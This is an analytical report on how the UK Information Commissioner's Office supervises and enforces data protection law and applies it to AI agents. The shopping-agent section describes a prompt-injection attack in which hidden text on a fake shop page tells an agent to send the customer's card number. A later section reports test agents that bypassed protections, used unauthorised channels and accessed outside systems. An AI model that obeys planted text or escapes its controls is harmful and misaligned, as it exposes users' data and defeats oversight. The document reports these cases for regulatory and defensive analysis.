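The ICO argues that it should be judged by whether organisations change, and that a fine is only one way to change them. In *Objective 1* it reports that its interventions work best and fastest when they make the law clearer and help organisations comply. It has promised to publish more of this analysis in 2026/27. Arnold (2026), in *Temporary Acting Accounting Officer's foreword*, describes the ICO as "a regulator that enables as well as enforces".

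His best example is cookies. The ICO checked the UK's 1,000 most visited websites and talked to the ones that broke the rules, and 979 now pass its checks. Arnold estimates that this gave 40 million people real control over online tracking. Fining hundreds of sites one by one would have taken many years. The ICO also credits its work with Meta for the company's decision to ask Facebook and Instagram users to consent to targeted advertising.

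In the cookie campaign, the ICO backed its talks with a threat, sending preliminary enforcement notices to 20 sites that still did not comply. Compliance was also easier to check than it is with AI. Anyone can visit a website and see whether it sets cookies before the visitor agrees, and the ICO plans to automate the check. But the ICO cannot tell from using a model whose posts the developer trained it on. The ten developers' commitments may have changed as much conduct as the cookie campaign did, but the ICO has not published comparable evidence.

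Some of the ICO's other measures reveal little about how well it protects people. It estimates that its work brought businesses about £233 million in savings and new revenue over five years, and 77% of the organisations it surveyed agreed that it was clear about the law, up from 72% two years earlier. A regulator that never enforced anything could also score well on both. The ICO's figures for the public are less encouraging, with only 16% of people aware of their data rights. Even its headline claim about children is uncertain. Arnold writes that platforms have improved privacy for over 11 million children, while *Objective 1* gives more than one million. One of these figures may be a typing error, but readers cannot tell which.

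A better argument for supervision is that appeals take years and the ICO sometimes loses, as it mostly did against Experian. If the ICO had fined Snap for its first four assessments, Snap could have appealed while My AI stayed on the market. But the ICO can combine talks with penalties. It could have accepted Snap's fifth assessment and also reprimanded the company for the first four, which would have taken little effort and put a breach on the public record.

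### Pressure to support growth

In January 2025 the ICO proposed a single set of AI rules to ministers as one of five commitments to help the economy. The others covered training for small businesses, trials of new technology, less intrusive online advertising and easier transfers of data abroad.

The proposal for trials goes furthest, as it would let some companies set aside specific legal requirements for a limited time. Organisations in the ICO's existing regulatory sandbox get advice from its staff while they develop a product, but they must obey the same law as everyone else. In a trial, a start-up might test a tool that takes notes for care workers without meeting one of the usual duties, while the ICO watches for harm. Slaughter and May reports that the ICO has government funding for the design work and plans a citizens' jury on the idea. Parliament would have to change the law before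 any trial involving real people.

The ICO has also considered relaxing enforcement in online advertising. In July 2025 it consulted on which low-risk uses of data it would not act against, even where a company had not obtained consent. Its update to the government in early 2026 no longer mentioned this idea and instead proposed that ministers change the rules. This is better because Parliament can debate a change in the law but has no vote on a regulator's decision to ignore breaches.

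On 29 May, the ICO (2026) answered the ministers' January request for a plan on AI innovation. It said that over the next year it would work on the statutory code, write guidance on AI agents and help consumers with increasingly personalised products. It also promised a new AI strategy. Its public summary of the reply does not mention investigations or fines, perhaps only because the ministers had asked about innovation.

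It is hard to show that this pressure has weakened enforcement. The ICO published its growth update, a letter from its chief executive, on 2 February 2026 and opened the Grok investigation the next day. It also imposed far larger fines in 2025/26, when the pressure was already strong, than in the year before. But pressure would be more likely to affect the cases the ICO never opens, which do not appear in its statistics. If the ICO published its reasons for declining serious AI cases, outsiders could see how often economic growth was one of them.

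### What evidence would settle the argument

The two sides disagree partly because they count different things. Critics count penalties, and the ICO counts changes that organisations report. Better evidence would measure how organisations behave after each kind of intervention:

| Evidence | Result that would support the ICO | Result that would support its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Independent tests of the ten developers' models, repeated over time | Models reveal less personal data and filters catch more of it | Only the privacy notices have improved |
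| A second review of employers that use recruitment software | Most now tell applicants about automated decisions and offer human review | The failures of 2025 persist |
| Conduct of other platforms before and after the Reddit fine | They had already improved their age checks after the ICO's letters | They improved mainly after the fine |
| Safeguards in other image generators after the Grok investigation | Companies added them when the ICO published its expectations | Companies waited for a penalty, or did nothing |

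The ICO could get stronger evidence by running an experiment. Suppose it identified 200 employers that use software to reject applicants, sent guidance to all of them, and chose half at random for a compulsory audit. A year later it could check how many in each group told applicants about the software. If 50 of the audited employers and 45 of the others did so, guidance alone would have achieved nearly as much. If the figures were 80 and 30, the critics would have good evidence that companies respond mainly to compulsion. Random selection matters because the ICO normally investigates the worst offenders and talks to more cooperative companies, so simply comparing those two groups would be misleading.

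Such an experiment would not work for foundation models, because there are too few large developers to divide into groups. Instead, the ICO would have to publish what it asked each developer to change, by what date, and whether its own tests confirmed the change. It could use its power to demand expert reports to obtain this evidence even from an unwilling developer.

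## How does the ICO think the law applies to AI agents?

The ICO thinks that data protection law already covers AI agents, and that a company remains responsible for what its agents do with personal data. It first set this out on 8 January 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report* (2026). By the end of the year it had questioned developers whose agents had accessed outside systems, collected evidence for new guidance and warned companies that sell agents to consumers. It had also admitted that some questions about agents were new.

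### The Tech Futures report

The ICO's report on agentic AI is part of its Tech Futures series, which explores technologies before the ICO has settled its position on them. In *Next steps*, the ICO describes the report as early thinking about "speculative opportunities and risks" and asks readers not to treat it as guidance. Staff drew on desk research and interviews, and looked two to five years ahead. A&O Shearman's *The Future Of Agentic AI And Its Data Protection Implications* (2026) calls the ICO the first data protection regulator to tackle the subject. Data Protection Report's *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the ICO did not try to prescribe how companies should reduce the risks.

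The ICO's *Introduction* to the report defines an agent as any software that carries out tasks with some degree of automation, including a program that reorders stock when a shop runs low. *Agentic AI* is narrower. It combines a large language model, or another foundation model, with tools, databases, memory or an operating system, and can to some extent take in varied information, plan, act and learn. The ICO excluded chatbots that have no access to outside tools, even if their sellers call them agents. In October it adopted a new definition, which allows for the possibility that an agent may set its own intermediate goals. For example, if a user asks an agent to buy a washing machine, it might search her emails for her kitchen's measurements without being told to.

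The ICO could not predict how capable agents would become or how widely people would use them, so it described four possible futures. The table draws on the ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*:

| Scenario | Use | Capability | Main source of harm | Effect on the ICO's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents | Low | Low | A few organisations give agents tasks they cannot do | A manageable number of complaints |
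| Just good enough to be everywhere | High | Low | Agents often fail | Frequent demands to intervene |
| Agents in waiting | Low | High | People misuse agents that work well | Few cases, each complex and different |
| Ubiquitous agents | High | High | Agents work as intended but invade privacy | Complex investigations, with mistakes hard to find |

In the second scenario, an agent might send a customer's address to the wrong seller. In the fourth, it might do what its user asks and compile a file on her neighbour from a dozen public sources. Better technology would prevent the mistake with the address but make it easier to compile the file.

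### A shopping agent

Suppose a company sells an agent that finds and buys things for people. The agent runs on another firm's language model and pays through a third firm's service. A customer gives it access to her payment card, email, calendar and bank account, then asks it to buy her brother a birthday present for less than £50.

Each of the three companies may say that another is the controller. Legal 500 reports that some developers told the ICO they were controllers only for building, maintaining and securing their systems. The ICO wants a broad reading of "controller", which could include whoever sets an agent's permissions and access controls. If the model's developer decides that every agent using its model must store screenshots for 30 days, it may be a controller for those screenshots. The agent cannot be responsible, because it is not a legal person. The company cannot leave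 everything to the customer, because the ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* says members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent.

The ICO also fears that companies will define their purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do. "Helping you manage your life" would be that broad, while "finding and buying items you ask for" is specific enough for the customer to know what to expect. An agent might see in a customer's calendar that she is moving house and tell an insurer. In the ICO's view, an agent's ability to spot a new use for data does not make that use compatible with the original purpose. The ICO warned that companies cannot reuse data freely by calling product development "research". Legal 500 contrasts this with ICO guidance from February 2026, under which training an algorithm to make better decisions can qualify as scientific research.

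To buy the present, the agent needs a way to pay and a delivery address, but not five years of bank statements. The people the ICO interviewed disagreed about how much access to allow. Some thought users should start with little and add more once the agent had proved reliable. Others favoured wide access from the start, because agents perform better with more context. Under the ICO's existing guidance, the chance that data might be useful later is not a good enough reason to give an agent access to it. Better design could reduce the conflict, for example by letting the agent ask the bank whether the customer can afford the present and receive only a yes or no. The ICO's *Innovation opportunities* suggests a similar arrangement, in which an agent examines information on a person's own device and reports only its conclusion.

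The customer's instruction does not give the company a lawful basis for everything the agent does. A contract covers only what is objectively necessary for the service she requested, and her brother has no contract with the company. The company would probably rely on legitimate interests to use his address. If the agent reads information stored on the customer's phone, PECR may also require her consent.

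A customer's bank statements might include payments to a fertility clinic. An agent that used them to recommend baby clothes would be using health data, even though the company only wanted to sell presents. The ICO's usual test for inferred data depends on what the organisation intended, which is hard to apply when software makes an inference that nobody planned. In its report, the ICO tells organisations to check in advance whether an agent could infer and use such data. If it could, they need an Article 9 condition and must tell people about the possibility, or they can restrict the agent technically. Explicit consent would work only if the customer had a real choice, for instance if the agent would still buy presents without using her health data.

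Errors become more likely as an agent takes more steps. In an invented example, an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, with independent errors, will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only about 67% of the time. A small error rate therefore matters more for an agent than for a chatbot that answers one question. The ICO warns of "cascading hallucinations", in which one agent invents a fact and passes it to databases or other agents. An error in an agent's memory can affect many later decisions.

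The ICO gives the example of a lettings company whose AI agent judges a prospective tenant on incorrect information. The agent might, for instance, confuse him with a man of the same name who was evicted. If it uses only sources the company has approved, staff can probably find the mistake. If it searches the web, draws its own conclusions and shares them with other agents, staff may not know which records to correct. For the same reason, they may struggle to find all his data if he asks for a copy. If the agent rejects him, the rules on automated decisions may apply to the whole process, even if an employee approved one step.

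The tenant also needs to know that an agent is using his data. The ICO doubts that one general notice at the start is enough, because where an agent gets data and who receives it can change each time it runs. It suggests prompts while the agent works and accepts that these add "friction". But a customer who gets 20 prompts while buying one present will probably stop reading them.

Security is a particular problem for an agent that can spend money. A criminal could set up a fake shop and hide a line of text on the page telling agents to send him the customer's card number. The language model receives the page in the same form as its owner's instructions, so it may follow the hidden text. The ICO wants companies to limit what agents can access, require human approval for risky actions, and register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions for the agent. It describes an agent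 that can buy automatically up to a certain sum but must ask before spending more. A £50 limit would reduce the loss from one bad purchase but would not help if the agent revealed the card number. The company could prevent that by leaving the number with the payment firm and never giving it to the agent.

A single breach of a personal assistant with access to someone's messages, accounts and perhaps identity documents could expose all of that information. At work, employees may create temporary agents without telling the data protection officer, who monitors the organisation's compliance. But agents could also protect privacy by comparing a website's terms with their users' preferences. Two in five UK adults told researchers working for the ICO that they never read cookie policies or settings.

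### The enquiries into agent testing

In October 2026 the ICO confirmed that it had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI. Earlier that year, some AI agents had reportedly bypassed protections, used unauthorised communication channels and accessed outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

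The ICO asked developers and their testing partners what risk assessments and safeguards they had at the time. Their answers are relevant to the duties to assess high-risk processing before it starts, build data protection into a system's design, keep personal data secure and show that they comply with the law. The ICO said the reports raised potential concerns about safeguards, accountability and oversight, but did not accuse any organisation of breaking the law.

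A case could be difficult if it is unclear whether the developer needed an impact assessment or whether it was the controller. A developer that tests an agent only on invented data may conclude that it needs no assessment because it is not using personal data, but that conclusion is unsafe if the agent can get out of the test. If an agent breaks into another company's server and copies a list of users' email addresses, the developer could argue that it is not the controller because it never decided to collect the list. The ICO would probably answer that the developer chose the agent's task, tools and limits. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". A tribunal might still have to decide whether those choices made the developer a controller for the list.

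The incidents also show a weakness in the ICO's January scenarios, which assumed that if agents became highly capable, developers would also have made some progress in controlling them. The reports describe agents capable enough to get past the controls placed on them.

In October, the ICO said its enquiries were ongoing. They are less formal than its investigation into Grok, and the ICO had announced no outcome by 24 November.

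### Evidence, guidance and consumer products

The ICO opened a call for evidence on 8 October, the same day it published its report on foundation models. The call has 45 questions, according to National Law Review's *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI* (2026), covering security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose limitation, and lawful basis. The ICO asked how organisations were handling these problems and what further guidance they wanted. It also set out its current expectations, so the call is a better guide to its thinking than the January report. TLT's *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence* (2026) links the timing partly to the recent incidents. The call closed on 20 November, and the ICO plans to publish guidance in spring 2027.

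On 24 November William Malcolm wrote a blog post for developers of consumer agents. He expects companies to build in privacy protection from the start, show ongoing compliance, and reduce risks to the wider public as well as to users. He wrote that "we will act" if companies rush to market without considering privacy risks or giving users meaningful control. Malcolm also acknowledged that consumer agents raise "some novel questions" about how the law applies. For example, an agent's permissions may change as it works, which could create security risks, and people may not understand the risks of what they have authorised. That week the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agents that the ICO had co-sponsored.

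Malcolm's post includes advice for the public, written with the Competition and Markets Authority. People are advised to check what an agent can do without asking, whether a permission is for one task or permanent, and what the agent remembers. They are also advised to start with limited access and think carefully before sharing information about other people. This is sensible, but in January the ICO had doubted that ordinary users could govern agents, so the advice can only supplement the controls that suppliers build in.

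The ICO is also studying chatbots that adapt to their users, including general-purpose chatbots and those designed for role-play or companionship. A man might tell a companion chatbot about his medication, marriage and debts over several months. If the chatbot remembers this, he may find it more useful, but the company then holds health data and a detailed profile of him. In the January report, the ICO warned that personalisation could embed such details in a model, from which other people might extract them. The ICO is researching public concerns and talking to the companies, but has not yet said what limits it expects on a chatbot's memory.

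### The argument over existing law

The ICO argues that companies may lose some control over how agents behave, but still choose whether to deploy them and how much risk to accept. Other regulators take a similar view. According to SCL's *When AI Acts*, the Competition and Markets Authority said in March 2026 that the same consumer law applies whether a business uses human or AI agents to deal with customers. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that all four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum think existing law applies, but that applying several sets of rules to one agent makes coordination harder. For instance, a shopping agent that arranged a loan could concern three of them.

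Lawyers doubt that the rules will work smoothly. Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection* asks whether laws written with human decision-makers in mind can apply coherently to machines that act with significant independence. National Law Review points out that a controller may not know in advance what data an agent will collect or where it will send it. The controller must still give people accurate information and have a lawful basis. The UK government's *Data regulation in the age of AI and other data-intensive technologies* also accepts that advances in AI may test how the rules are interpreted.

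In its report, the ICO cites researchers who argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI, meaning systems that write and run their own code beyond set limits. Others think proper controls could make such systems safe enough. *How the Technical Mechanisms of Agentic AI Outpace Global Legal Frameworks* (2026) compares official definitions of agentic AI, including the ICO's, with the technical documentation of six developers, and argues that the law is falling behind.

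The ICO argues persuasively that the law applies to AI agents. If a company could avoid responsibility by giving software more freedom, the least controlled agents would face the fewest rules. But a company may know that the law applies and still not know how to comply. For an agent that books restaurant tables, a company can state a clear purpose, list the data the agent needs and test what it does. Doing this is much harder for an assistant that may take on any task, and the most straightforward reading of the law is that the company should restrict the assistant until the company can do all three.

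In *Innovation opportunities*, the ICO wrote that agents "must never take actions that break the law", but no developer can guarantee this for a system that predicts text by probability. The ICO may eventually admit the same difficulty with general-purpose agents as it has with foundation model training. When respondents asked in 2024 for an example of a specific enough purpose, it gave none. The ICO would help developers more by publishing an example of a general-purpose assistant it considers lawful, with the assistant's purposes, permissions and records set out, than by stating again that the law applies.
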